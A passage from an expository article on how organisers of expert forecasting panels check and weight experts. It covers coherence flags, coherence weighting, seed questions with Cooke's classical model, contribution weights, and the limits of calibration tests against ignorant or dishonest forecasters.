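The repaired forecast will score better than the original whichever candidate wins. If the first candidate wins, the squared errors total 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.5 for the original answers and about 0.487 for the repaired ones. If the second wins, the totals are 0.7 and 0.687, and if the third wins, they are 0.9 and 0.887. The improvement is 0.0133 every time, which is the distance squared. Hess and Levine present a theorem, first proved by Predd and colleagues, that covers every proper scoring rule. If organisers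 choose the measure of distance to match the scoring rule, the nearest coherent forecast scores better than an incoherent one whatever happens, by at least the amount of incoherence.

An incoherent forecaster therefore always loses some accuracy, though often not much. In the election example, repairing the incoherence gains 0.0133, while the choice of favourite makes a difference of up to 0.4.

The choice of distance matters most for rare events. Suppose the expert's answers were 0.7, 0.4 and 0.02. The nearest coherent set by straight-line distance is 0.65, 0.35 and 0, so the repair gives an unlikely outcome a probability of zero. Hess and Levine also examine a measure based on the logarithmic scoring rule, which shifts the log-odds of all three answers by the same amount and gives about 0.644, 0.341 and 0.016. This repair is better for a panel on catastrophic risks, because people want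 to know the small probabilities.

Distances also tend to grow with the number of related questions, so organisers should only compare experts who answered the same ones.

### Seven flags in a survey of economists

Karger and colleagues used coherence checks in their survey on the economic effects of AI. They described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and asked participants how likely each was. Participants then forecast economic outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both overall and under each scenario. The researchers ran seven checks on each participant's median estimates.

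| Flag | When a forecast receives it |
|---|---|
| 1 | The overall forecast differs from the weighted average of the scenario forecasts by more than five times its own size |
| 2 | The overall forecast lies outside the range of the scenario forecasts |
| 3 | The scenario forecasts are not in the expected order from slow to rapid progress |
| 4 | AI progress moves the outcome in the opposite direction from the one that more than 85% of participants expect |
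| 5 | AI progress moves the outcome in different directions in 2030 and 2050 |
| 6 | A forecast falls outside wide limits that participants could not see, such as −2% to 30% for annual economic growth |
| 7 | The unemployment rate and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs add up to more than 100% |

Only some of these flags are tests of logic, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable forecasts may be flagged. Flag 4 marks disagreement with the majority, which an informed minority would also show. Flag 6 depends on what the organisers consider plausible. The survey's literature review discusses models in which AI causes explosive growth, and an economist who believed one of them and forecast 35% would receive this flag.

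Flag 2 is a real contradiction even though the forecasts are medians. If the median growth forecast is at least 2% in every scenario, the chance of growth below 2% is at most a half in each scenario and therefore overall, so the overall median can't be below 2%. The weighted average in Flag 1 is less secure because medians, unlike means, generally can't be combined by weighted averaging. Karger and colleagues had to assume that each participant's mean and median were equal.

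Take an invented expert who forecasts growth of 2% under slow progress, 2.5% under moderate progress and 4% under rapid progress, with probabilities of 40%, 45% and 15%. The weighted average is

0.4 × 2 + 0.45 × 2.5 + 0.15 × 4 = 2.525%.

The expert means to enter 2.5% as the overall forecast but types 0.25%. This is below the lowest scenario forecast, so the answer gets Flag 2. It also gets Flag 1 because the gap of 2.275 points is more than five times 0.25.

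If the expert types 25% instead, Flag 2 applies again but Flag 1 does not, because the gap is about 22.5 points and five times the overall forecast is 125. With the threshold as published, Flag 1 can't catch an overall forecast that is too high unless some of the numbers are negative. It also can't catch any forecast of labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) near today's 62%, since the weighted average would have to exceed 372%. Flag 6 doesn't catch the 25% either, because it is below the 30% limit, so only the range check does.

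A second invented expert believes that rapid AI progress would cause a political crisis. This expert forecasts growth of 2.4% with slow progress, 2.1% with moderate progress and 1% with rapid progress, and 2.1% overall. If nearly everyone else expects AI to raise growth, the expert will get Flag 4. But the overall forecast of 2.1% lies between 1% and 2.4%, so the forecasts do not contradict each other.

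### What happened to the flagged forecasts

Karger and colleagues emailed the economists, AI experts and superforecasters (people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments) whose answers had at least one flag. Each email described the check and listed the person's flagged answers. The researchers invited recipients to correct misunderstandings and typing errors, but told them they did not have to change anything that reflected their true beliefs. Those who reported spending substantial time on the review could get another $50.

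After the revisions, only Flag 2 led to exclusion. If an expert's overall forecast was still outside its own range, the researchers dropped that expert's forecasts for that outcome and year but kept the rest. The second invented expert would have stayed in. The first would have lost only the growth forecasts, and only if they had ignored the email.

The graphs of economic growth include only people with a full set of growth forecasts. The table shows how many of these people there were before and after the whole process, and the median forecasts of annual growth under rapid progress.

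| Group | People | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 → 64 | 3.5% → 3.3% | 3.5% → 3.5% |
| AI experts | 52 → 47 | 4.0% → 3.7% | 5.4% → 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 38 → 35 | 3.9% → 3.7% | 4.5% → 4.0% |
| General public | 401 → 261 | 3.8% → 3.5% | 5.0% → 4.5% |

The three expert groups lost 13 of 159 people, or 8%, while the public lost 35%. For labour force participation, the public sample fell even further, from 401 to 226. These rates are not a fair comparison of how coherent the groups were, because the researchers never asked members of the public to revise their answers. Incentives also differed, since the public earned a flat $30 or $40, whereas the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours.

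The medians barely changed. The economists' overall growth forecast stayed at 2.5% for both years, and the largest change in the table is half a percentage point. Forecasts of labour force participation also changed little. For example, the AI experts' median for 2050 under rapid progress fell from 55% to 54%.

This is reassuring about the survey's results, but it is weaker evidence of whether the checks were worthwhile, since a few wild answers would hardly have moved the medians. A survey that reports means, or one about rare events, would benefit more from the same checks.

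### Do coherent people forecast better?

Coherence checks can catch mistakes whether or not coherent people are better forecasters. If coherent people do forecast better, organisers can also give their answers more weight.

Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, report that most studies had found only a weak link between coherence and accuracy. Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, argue that some of the early studies had too few participants to find one. Those studies had also measured coherence by average error, so a person whose probabilities added up to 110% on one question and 90% on the next would have looked perfectly coherent.

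Mellers and colleagues tested superforecasters, undergraduates, and less accurate forecasters from the same tournaments. The superforecasters did as well as or better than the other groups on every type of task, including problems about updating probabilities. But some of the superforecasters, and none of the less accurate forecasters, had been trained in probabilistic reasoning, so training may explain part of the difference.

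Stronger evidence comes from coherence weighting, which gives more weight in the average to people whose answers are more coherent. Predd and colleagues' *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008) presents a method that also lets experts skip questions they don't feel able to answer. Wang and colleagues' *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) applies the approach on a much larger scale, to nearly half a million estimates by about 16,000 people on the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility made the combined forecasts significantly more accurate than weighting everyone equally.

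Collins and colleagues attribute one simple formula to Wang's team. A person whose answers are at distance *d* from coherence gets the weight

*w* = e^(−β*d*),

where β sets how harshly the formula treats incoherence. A perfectly coherent person always has a weight of 1. The election forecaster with a distance of 0.115 would have a weight of 0.89 if β is 1, about 0.32 if β is 10, and practically zero if β is 100.

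In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013), Karvetski and colleagues reported an improvement of up to 30% over a simple average. Their method repairs each person's probabilities before weighting them, so the 30% includes the gain from the repair. Collins and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by reanalysing the data with repaired probabilities in both the weighted and unweighted averages. Weighting reduced the average error by up to 21.4%. In a second data set, where 2,858 people worked out probabilities from statistics about two species of turtle, it reduced the error by up to 38.0%.

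These are the best results from many combinations of formula, harshness and group size, so an organiser who has to choose the settings in advance should expect weaker results. Karvetski's participants were 58 psychology undergraduates answering general-knowledge questions, not experts forecasting the future.

### Why coherence goes with knowledge

The undergraduates rated sets of related statements, such as that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. Someone who knows the answer will give 100%, 0% and 100%, which are coherent even if the person knows no probability theory. Someone who is guessing might say 60%, 30% and 70%. The third answer should be 90%, but the person would have to remember the first two to work that out.

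This probably explains why weighting worked better when the experimenters spread the related statements out than when they grouped them. In the spread-out version, participants went through all the other topics before returning to the moon landing. People who knew the answer still gave coherent probabilities, while people who were guessing had forgotten their earlier answers. When the statements appeared together, people who understood the rules could make their guesses add up.

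Organisers have to choose between showing related questions side by side and spreading them out. Showing them together helps experts avoid contradictions, and Collins and colleagues recommend making coherence easy when the task is to reason correctly with probabilities. Spreading them out produces more contradictions, but those contradictions are more useful for identifying who knows the subject. A panel that pays experts by the hour will probably prefer to show the questions together, since this gives better answers and the panel can still repair or query any contradictions that remain.

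Coherence on one topic was a poor guide to accuracy on another. When Collins and colleagues weighted people by their coherence on the other 59 general-knowledge topics, the improvement was small if the statements were spread out and almost nothing if they were together. Someone who knows a lot about the moon landings may know nothing about opera. The turtle problems gave better results, because a person who can apply Bayes' theorem to one of them can usually apply it to the next. For a forecasting panel that covers many subjects, weighting or querying individual answers therefore makes more sense than distrusting all of a person's answers because some are incoherent. Karger and colleagues' rule of dropping forecasts for one outcome and keeping the others is consistent with this approach.

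### Asking the same question twice

Repeating a question lets organisers check an expert's consistency even when they can't find out the right answer. Mellers and colleagues describe a 1998 study by Skånér, Strender and Bring, who asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure from descriptions of patients. The doctors saw 45 cases, five of which appeared twice. Their two estimates were within 10 percentage points of each other in 62% of the repeated cases, 11 to 20 points apart in 25%, and more than 20 points apart in 13%. The doctors were making a familiar kind of judgement, so a forecaster whose estimate moves by 10 points on a harder question isn't necessarily careless.

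Being consistent is easy for anyone who gives the same answer to everything. Weiss and Shanteau therefore proposed that a good judge should also give different answers to different cases. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau ratio divides discrimination, the variation between an expert's answers to different cases, by inconsistency, the variation between answers to the same case. One way to calculate it is

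ratio = *r* × (variance of the case averages) / (average variance within a case),

where *r* is the number of times the expert judges each case. Random answers give a ratio of around 1.

Suppose an expert judges three patients twice and gives 10% and 20% for the first, 45% and 55% for the second, and 80% and 90% for the third. The case averages are 15, 50 and 85, with a variance of 1,225. The variance within each case is 50, so the ratio is 2 × 1,225 / 50 = 49. A second expert gives 30% and 50%, then 60% and 40%, then 45% and 65%. The case averages are 40, 50 and 55, and the variance within each case is 200. The ratio is about 0.6, so the second expert's answers hardly depend on which patient is being judged.

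There is little evidence that this ratio predicts accuracy. Mellers and colleagues cite a study of experienced golfers in which a combined measure of consistency and discrimination correlated strongly with putting accuracy. Unlike forecasting, putting has an obvious right answer and immediate feedback. The ratio also doesn't detect constant bias. If the first expert added 10 points to every answer to make the disease look more common, the ratio would still be 49.

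Repetition is harder to arrange in a forecasting survey than in a medical one. An economist who sees the same question twice in an hour will probably remember the first answer. After three months the economist may have forgotten it, but the economy will have changed, so a different answer could be a sensible update. Organisers could reword the question instead. For example, they could combine the repeat with the complement test by asking for the chance that growth will be above 3% and later for the chance that it will be 3% or less.

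### Evidence from AI forecasters

Researchers have also tested coherence as a sign of accuracy in AI forecasters, which can answer thousands of related questions. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), consistency on tests based on conditional probabilities was the best guide to accuracy and correlated strongly with Brier score. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes a model trained to adjust another forecaster's answers. In three training runs, it lowered the Brier score from 0.152 to between 0.137 and 0.139. Some of that gain may come from the model learning to forecast better rather than from consistency itself.

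*The best forecasters agree with themselves*, a 2026 study of nine AI forecasting agents by FutureSearch, a company that builds such agents, tested for more than whether forecasts obey the rules of probability. It reports that recent agents rarely break those rules but can still give answers that make little sense together. In the paper's example, an agent puts the chance of Russia invading a European country other than Ukraine at 8%, and the chance of it invading Austria at 7%. The forecasts are coherent because the chance for Austria is lower than the chance for all these countries combined, but they imply that if Russia invades any of them, there is an 88% chance that it invades Austria.

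An AI model reviewed each agent's forecasts for contradictions of this kind and revised the numbers. FutureSearch measured inconsistency by how far these revisions moved the forecasts, in percentage points per question. The most consistent agent's forecasts moved 0.96 points and were the most accurate, while the least consistent agent's moved 2.04 points and were the least accurate. Across the nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

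On 1,430 questions with known outcomes, Brier scores could statistically separate the two agents in 22 of the 36 possible pairs of nine agents, while the consistency measure separated 26 pairs without using any outcomes. This could be very useful for questions about 2050, where waiting for the outcomes is impractical. The revised forecasts were also more accurate than the originals for all nine agents, but the improvement was statistically significant for only four, and the largest improvement lowered the Brier score by 0.0031.

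The company was studying a method it uses in its own product, and the study included only nine agents. The measure also depends on what the reviewing model finds plausible, since the model has to know something about Europe to find the Austria forecast absurd. An agent may therefore look consistent partly because it shares the reviewer's beliefs, which would make the measure partly a test of agreement with others. A human expert with a good reason to worry about Austria would be rated inconsistent, even though their answers would not violate the rules of probability.

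### Who passes and who fails

Many careless people fail coherence tests, but some pass by accident. In the turtle experiments, Collins and colleagues found four people who had answered 50% to every question. Their answers were coherent, so weighting that strongly favored coherence gave them a lot of influence. Larger groups were more likely to include one of them, so accuracy sometimes got worse as the group grew from 25 to 100.

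People who answer 50% may be inattentive or may mean that they have no idea. Karvetski and colleagues call this the "fifty-fifty blip". Such answers pass the complement test, because 50% and 50% add up to 100%. They also pass the part-whole and range tests, and they are consistent when repeated. But they fail if the survey asks about two events that can't both happen and then about the chance that either will. The first two answers imply 100% for the third, not 50%. The nearest coherent answers are 33%, 33% and 67%, at a distance of 0.29. Karvetski and colleagues found that weighting worked better when they left out the complement test and relied on sums like this one.

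Coherence tests are almost useless against a careful liar. A saboteur who wants to play down a danger can coherently put its probability at 0% by 2030, 0% by 2040 and 100% for never happening. A strategic expert can do the same with less extreme numbers by answering every question as someone who held the convenient belief would. Lying coherently is harder when there are many related questions placed far apart, but contributors can keep notes of their earlier answers to stay consistent.

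Coherence weighting may even help a saboteur. Suppose an honest expert puts the chance of an event at 5% and later puts the chance that it won't happen at 93%. The distance is only 0.014, but if β is 100 the expert's weight falls to 0.24, while a saboteur who said 0% and 100% keeps a weight of 1. Organisers who fear sabotage should therefore use a small β or ignore small distances. Collins and colleagues treated distances of up to 0.01 as zero in the turtle experiments, to avoid penalising people for rounding.

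Sound experts can fail these checks because of a typing error or a confusing form. For example, an expert who expects growth of 2.5% a year might misread the question as asking for total growth over five years and answer about 13%. If this happens on one question, the answer will clash with the others, and an email will probably clear it up. If the expert misreads every growth question in the same way, all the growth forecasts will be about five times too high but will still fit together. Only Flag 6 could catch that kind of error, but it would miss this one because its limit for growth is 30%.

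## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

Since a careful liar can pass every coherence test, organisers also need to compare experts' answers with what happens. The quickest way is to include seed questions (called gold questions on crowdsourcing platforms), whose answers the organisers already know or will soon know. The informed minority do better on seed questions than on most other checks, because an expert who disagrees with everyone else and is right gets a good score.

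### Choosing the questions

The simplest approach is to set a pass mark. Suppose contributors answer ten yes-or-no gold questions and need eight right to pass. Someone who guesses passes about 5% of the time, but an honest contributor who gets 80% of such questions right still fails about 32% of the time.

Experts on difficult subjects rarely know exact figures, so people who run expert panels usually ask for a range and test how well each expert judges their own uncertainty. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 41 questions about fishing, wildlife watching and water use in 2025, and about what the lakes would be like if ships had never brought in foreign species. They also answered 13 seed questions about the same activities in 2006. Government reports with the answers to the seed questions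 came out after the experts had responded.

Seed questions should come from the experts' own field. Colson and Cooke warn against almanac questions, such as the population of Venice, because experts do no better on them than other people and the results don't predict how well experts do in their own subject. They suggest drawing seed questions from unpublished data, forthcoming reports or new breakdowns of existing figures.

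Good seed questions can be hard to find. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues struggled to write questions about the Great Barrier Reef that new data would settle within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely (*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, 2020). They also point out that judging which seeds are relevant is partly subjective. It is still unclear how much a seed can differ from the real questions before it stops predicting performance on them.

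### Cooke's classical model

The best-known way to turn seed answers into weights is the classical model, which Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. For every question, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, which divide the possible values into four intervals. If the expert judges uncertainty well, the true values should fall into these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

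The organisers then count where the true values of the seeds fell. Here are the counts for two invented experts who each answered ten seeds.

| True value | Expected count | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 4.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 4.5 | 2 | 5 |
| Above the 95% quantile | 0.5 | 3 | 0 |

The calibration score measures how well the counts match the expected shares. Cooke (2022), in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, gives the formula. If *N* is the number of seeds, *s*ₖ the share of true values in interval *k* and *p*ₖ the expected share, the test statistic is

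2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ).

An empty interval adds nothing. For Expert A, the statistic is

20 × (2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45)) ≈ 15.0.

The organisers compare this statistic with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares add up to 1 and only three can vary freely. The p-value is about 0.002, so if Expert A's quantiles were right, counts this far from the expected ones would occur in only about two panels in a thousand. The p-value is the calibration score, so higher is better. Expert B's statistic is 1.5, which gives a score of 0.68.

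Experts could get a decent calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that includes every expert's quantiles and the true value, and usually extends it by 10% at each end. If interval *k* takes up a share *r*ₖ of that range, the expert's information on the question is

Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ),

and the information score is the average over all the questions. On a range from 0 to 100, an expert with quantiles of 10, 30 and 50 scores 0.58. Quantiles of 20, 30 and 40 are half as far apart and score twice as much, 1.16.

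An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. Suppose Expert A's information score is 1.16 and Expert B's is 0.58. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives about 0.002 for A and 0.40 for B, so Expert B gets over 99% of the weight. According to Cooke, information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of less than three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude, so overconfident experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges.

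Experts whose calibration score is below a cutoff get no weight. The organisers can fix the cutoff at a value such as 0.05 or 0.01, or try different cutoffs and keep the one that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. The cutoff also makes the score a proper scoring rule, but only when there are many seed questions.

In the Great Lakes study, the best cutoff left only two of the nine experts, with calibration scores of 0.45 and 0.10 and weights of 65% and 35%. The expert with the highest information score had a calibration score of less than two in a billion. The weighted combination scored 0.93 for calibration, the highest possible with 13 seeds, while an equally weighted one scored 0.04. The two combinations gave similar median estimates, but the equally weighted ranges were 34% wider on average.

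### What a zero weight means

An expert can get zero weight because their quantiles fitted the seed questions badly, or because adding them to the better experts would not have improved the panel's score. In 13 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, only one expert kept any weight. Cooke stresses that experts with zero weight are not "rejected". A study still reports their reasoning and uses their answers to help set the ranges for the information score.

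A zero weight isn't evidence of carelessness or dishonesty. The 33 studies, almost all conducted in person, had 322 established experts. Only 87 of them had a calibration score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Organisers who treated a score under 0.05 as a sign of bad faith would suspect 73% of these people, most of whom were probably just overconfident.

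Even very accurate experts can fail. Hemming and colleagues describe an expert whose median is exactly right on nine questions out of ten. The model counts a true value equal to the median as falling in the interval below it, so the counts across the four intervals could be 1, 9, 0 and 0, for a score of 0.003. An expert whose medians are always slightly too high would do just as badly, even if every true value were inside the 90% range.

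### Do performance weights help?

Colson and Cooke compared performance weights with equal weights in the 33 studies, scoring each by calibration times information. Performance weights won in 26 studies when the weights were set using some of the seeds and scored on the rest. They won in 31 when the organisers' weights were scored on the same seeds used to set them, but that test favours performance weights.

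*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) reports an analysis by Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani of every possible split of the seed questions in 62 studies. Performance weights outscored equal weights in 45 of the studies, and on average they scored about two and a half times as high. Performance weighting works badly when there are no good experts, as in a study of fistula where all eight scored poorly. When Cooke set the weights using only one or two seed questions, they beat equal weights in 21 of 55 trials.

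Robert Clemen, the most prominent critic of performance weighting, got a less favourable result in 2008. He removed one seed question at a time, set the weights using the others and predicted the answer to the one he had removed. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck.

Cooke replied that this procedure is biased against performance weights. Removing a question always shifts weight towards the experts who got it wrong. He illustrated this with coin tosses. One expert says the chance of heads is 80% and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. Removing one tail leaves one more head than tails, so the first expert gets four times the weight of the second and the forecast for heads rises to 68%. The missing toss was a tail, which the forecast now gives only a 32%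 chance. If the missing toss is a head instead, the forecast for heads falls to 32%.

This is a good reply to Clemen's test, but the later tests have a weakness too. The answers to the real questions became known in only two of the 45 studies in an earlier database, and in none of the 33. Nearly all the evidence therefore concerns how well performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others.

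Marti, Mazzuchi and Cooke (2021), in *Are Performance Weights Beneficial?*, tested whether the differences between experts are just luck, which they call the random expert hypothesis. If it is true, shuffling the answers among the members of a panel should make no difference. For each seed, they dealt out the panel's real answers at random to a set of invented experts. One invented expert might get the second expert's answer to the first question and the first expert's answer to the next. They made 1,000 shuffled panels for each of 44 studies and found that the real experts were significantly better calibrated. (Shuffling spreads the bad answers over everyone, so fewer people get a high score.)

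Cooke later extended the test to 58 studies. If the differences were luck, the average calibration score in a real panel should be at about the 50th percentile of the shuffled panels, but it was at the 76th. Cooke estimates that luck may still explain the differences in a fifth to a quarter of the studies.

Organisers can weight experts equally without accepting the random expert hypothesis, although Marti and colleagues argue otherwise. Organisers may believe that some experts are better than others but doubt that ten questions can identify them. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a similar objection by Bolger and Rowe, that assigning weights introduces uncertainty that equal weights avoid.

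Cooke co-wrote much of the favourable research, so Hemming and colleagues' more independent test is useful. They scored 58 experts, in eight groups, on 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef. The median group's combined score was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.60 with the best version of performance weights. Calibration was the same, and all the improvement came from narrower ranges. In some groups, the weighted best estimates were less accurate than those of a typical individual. The researchers call the improvement modest and say it is not guaranteed in other studies. They also tested the weights on the same questions they had used to set them.

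Performance weights may matter less than asking experts for ranges. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert Forecasting with and without Uncertainty Quantification and Weighting*, used data from 530 experts to compare three ways of getting a single best estimate from a panel. The first was to average the experts' medians. Combining their full distributions with equal weights, which requires no scoring, and taking the median of the result improved on that average by 46%. Using performance weights instead of equal weights raised the improvement to 65%.

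### How much ten questions can reveal

Most of the 33 studies had about ten seed questions, which is enough to detect only large differences. Cooke simulated severely overconfident experts, whose 90% ranges contain the truth 60% of the time, and compared them with perfectly calibrated ones.

| Seeds | Chance that the overconfident expert scores below 0.05 | Chance that the overconfident expert beats the perfect one |
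|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 24% |
| 10 | 54% | 14% |

If an overconfident expert's ranges contained the truth 80% of the time, even 50 seed questions would not be enough to distinguish that expert statistically from a well-calibrated one. No study in the database had more than 55 seed questions.

When a score is based on only a few questions, a single answer can change it a lot. Hemming and colleagues found that one more true value outside an expert's ranges lowered the calibration score from 0.93 to 0.53. When Cooke recalculated the weights in a study with 23 seed questions, leaving out a different one each time, one expert's weight varied from 41% to 100%.

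Seeds are also less informative if their answers depend on a common cause. Suppose all ten seeds ask about economic growth in different European countries last year, and an unexpected energy crisis lowered growth in all of them. Most of the true values will be below the experts' medians, and some may be below their 5% quantiles. An expert whose uncertainty was reasonable will then score badly because of one event.

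In simulations by Calleo (2026, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*), a test that should wrongly fail 5% of well-calibrated experts failed up to 68% of them when the seed questions were strongly related. Calleo estimates that the 18 to 21 seeds in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of seeds has a correlation of at least 0.25, they carry no more information than about 15 independent seeds, however many are used. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing seeds about different places, years and quantities.

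### Scoring forecasts as they resolve

When a panel runs for months, organisers can score its members on the real questions as the outcomes become known. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend that organisers with the resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%.

Forecasting tournaments usually rank people by average Brier score, which Cooke considers unsuitable for judging experts. In Cooke's example, two people forecast rain on 1,000 days. Both say 5% on a hundred days, 15% on another hundred, and so on up to 95%. The first forecaster is perfectly calibrated, so it rains on 5% of the days with a 5% forecast, and likewise for the other percentages. For the second forecaster, it never rains when the forecast is below 50% and always rains when it is above. The second forecaster's percentages are badly wrong,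 but their Brier score is better, at 0.0825 compared with 0.1675 for the first (lower is better).

Which forecaster is better depends on how people will use the forecasts. Someone who takes the percentages at face value may prefer the first. But the second can tell exactly which days will be wet, and organisers who noticed this could correct the percentages. The second forecaster is therefore very valuable to a panel that wants to find its informed minority, but the panel would reject this forecaster if it scored only calibration.

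A good Brier score can also come from copying the crowd. Budescu and Chen therefore proposed contribution weights in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), which measure how much the crowd worsens when a person is left out. For each resolved question, the organisers calculate the Brier score of the group's average with and without that person. The contribution is

*C* = average of (group's score without the person − group's score with the person).

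A positive *C* means the group does worse without the person. The organisers then drop everyone whose contribution isn't positive and weight the others by the size of their contributions. Someone who always repeats the average of the other answers has a contribution of zero, however good their own score is.

The mean forecast of the earlier panel of twenty experts was 12.5%. If the two informed experts are right that the chance is 40%, each has an expected contribution of about +0.008. The careful majority get −0.002 each and the saboteurs −0.004. The two careless experts, who said 50%, get +0.011 each, the highest on the panel, because the group's average was too low and their answers happened to raise it the most.

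The careless pair will lose their lucky gain if they leave the slider at 50% on every question. When the true chance is 5% and the other 18 experts say so, each careless expert has an expected contribution of about −0.0015. Eight such questions would cancel the gain. Contribution weights therefore also need many questions, preferably including some that the crowd gets right and some that it gets wrong.

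### Shortcuts

Organisers often can't wait for a hundred outcomes. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) used two seasons of a geopolitical tournament to compare track records with traits such as intelligence as predictors of accuracy. The traits were useful when forecasters had little track record, but past accuracy became the better predictor as results came in.

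*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. The test includes reasoning tasks, such as using base rates and updating on new evidence, and forecasts of real events, so part of the score isn't available until those events happen. In the forecasts, which Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues describe in *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, people give five quantiles for each future quantity.

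The top 20% of test-takers forecast about as accurately as superforecasters. But a panel that admitted only the top quarter would turn away a third of the superforecasters who took the test. The test measures general forecasting ability, so a virologist with an average score may still know far more about viruses than anyone else on the panel. An excellent score also doesn't show that someone will answer honestly.

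Reputation is the easiest substitute for scoring experts on questions with known answers, but it works poorly. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) describes six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and biosecurity. The experts introduced themselves and rated how well they expected themselves and each other to do on questions from their field. Self-ratings and peer ratings had a correlation of 0.85, and people with more experience generally got higher ratings.

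The ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. Burgman and colleagues measured accuracy by the size of people's errors, so a negative correlation means that highly rated experts did better. After discussion, the correlations in the six workshops ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, and none was statistically significant. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, so this does not prove that reputation is worthless. Five of the six correlations were negative, and the average was about −0.2, so reputation may help a little, but far too little to justify trusting the most senior person on a panel. Colson and Cooke report that weighting experts by their scientific citations can also produce badly calibrated results.

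### Passing a test without knowing anything

A contributor who knows almost nothing about a subject can get the best possible calibration score. Suppose the contributor knows only that the answers to ten seed questions all lie between 10 and 500.

| Number of seeds | 5% quantile | 50% quantile | 95% quantile | Where the truth must fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 700 | 800 | Below the 5% quantile |
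| 4 | 0 | 600 | 700 | Between 5% and 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 600 | Between 50% and 95% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 5 | Above the 95% quantile |

The counts are 1, 4, 4 and 1, as close as ten seeds can get to the expected shares, which gives a calibration score of 0.83. The information score can also be fairly high, because it rises when quantiles are close together, such as 0 and 5. Anyone who read these answers would see that they make no sense, so organisers should check the answers of highly weighted experts as well as their scores.

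A contributor who knows nothing about a subject can still be well calibrated over a long series of sensible-looking forecasts. Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can achieve this whatever the weather does. The forecaster needs to see each day's outcome before making the next forecast, and has to choose some forecasts at random.

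In a simple version of the method, the forecaster looks for a percentage that has matched the weather so far and uses it again. If there isn't one, two neighbouring percentages will have opposite errors. For example, it may have rained on more than 40% of the days given a 40% forecast and on less than 50% of the days given a 50% forecast. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random. Rain will make the record worse if the forecast was 40% and better if it was 50%, and a dry day will do the opposite. With the right odds of picking each percentage, the expected changes cancel out whatever the weather, so the errors become small compared with the number of days.

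Sandroni extended this result beyond calibration in *The Reproducible Properties of Correct Forecasts* (2003). If someone who knows the true probabilities will pass a test with a fixed number of questions at least 95% of the time, whatever those probabilities are, an ignorant forecaster can also pass it at least 95% of the time by choosing forecasts at random in the right way.

The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. If nature had to reveal its probabilities first, the forecaster could report them and would pass 95% of the time. By a standard theorem about games with one winner and one loser, going second is no advantage when both players can choose at random. So a forecaster who goes first and knows nothing must also have a random strategy that passes 95% of the time.

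Working out such a strategy could be extremely difficult, and few contributors are likely to try. The Foster and Vohra method also doesn't work on a single batch of seeds if experts don't see any answers until the end. But the theorems mean that passing a fixed test can't prove that someone knows the subject.

Comparing forecasters with each other partly avoids the problem. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) studies a test that favours whichever of two forecasters gave the actual outcomes the higher probability. Suppose an informed expert says 40% and a colleague says 5%. If the event happens, the informed expert gave the outcome 8 times the colleague's probability. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.6/0.95, or about 0.63. If four of the events happen across ten independent questions with these same forecasts, the overall ratio is 8⁴ × 0.63⁶, or about 260 to 1 in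 favour of the informed expert.

If one forecaster knows the true probabilities, the chance that a second forecaster finishes ahead by a factor of *K* or more is at most 1/*K*. This limit holds even if the second forecaster chooses forecasts at random. But the comparison only works if someone on the panel is informed, because someone will still finish first if everyone is ignorant. A forecaster who copies the informed expert's answers will tie for first place.

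### Good answers on the seeds and false ones elsewhere

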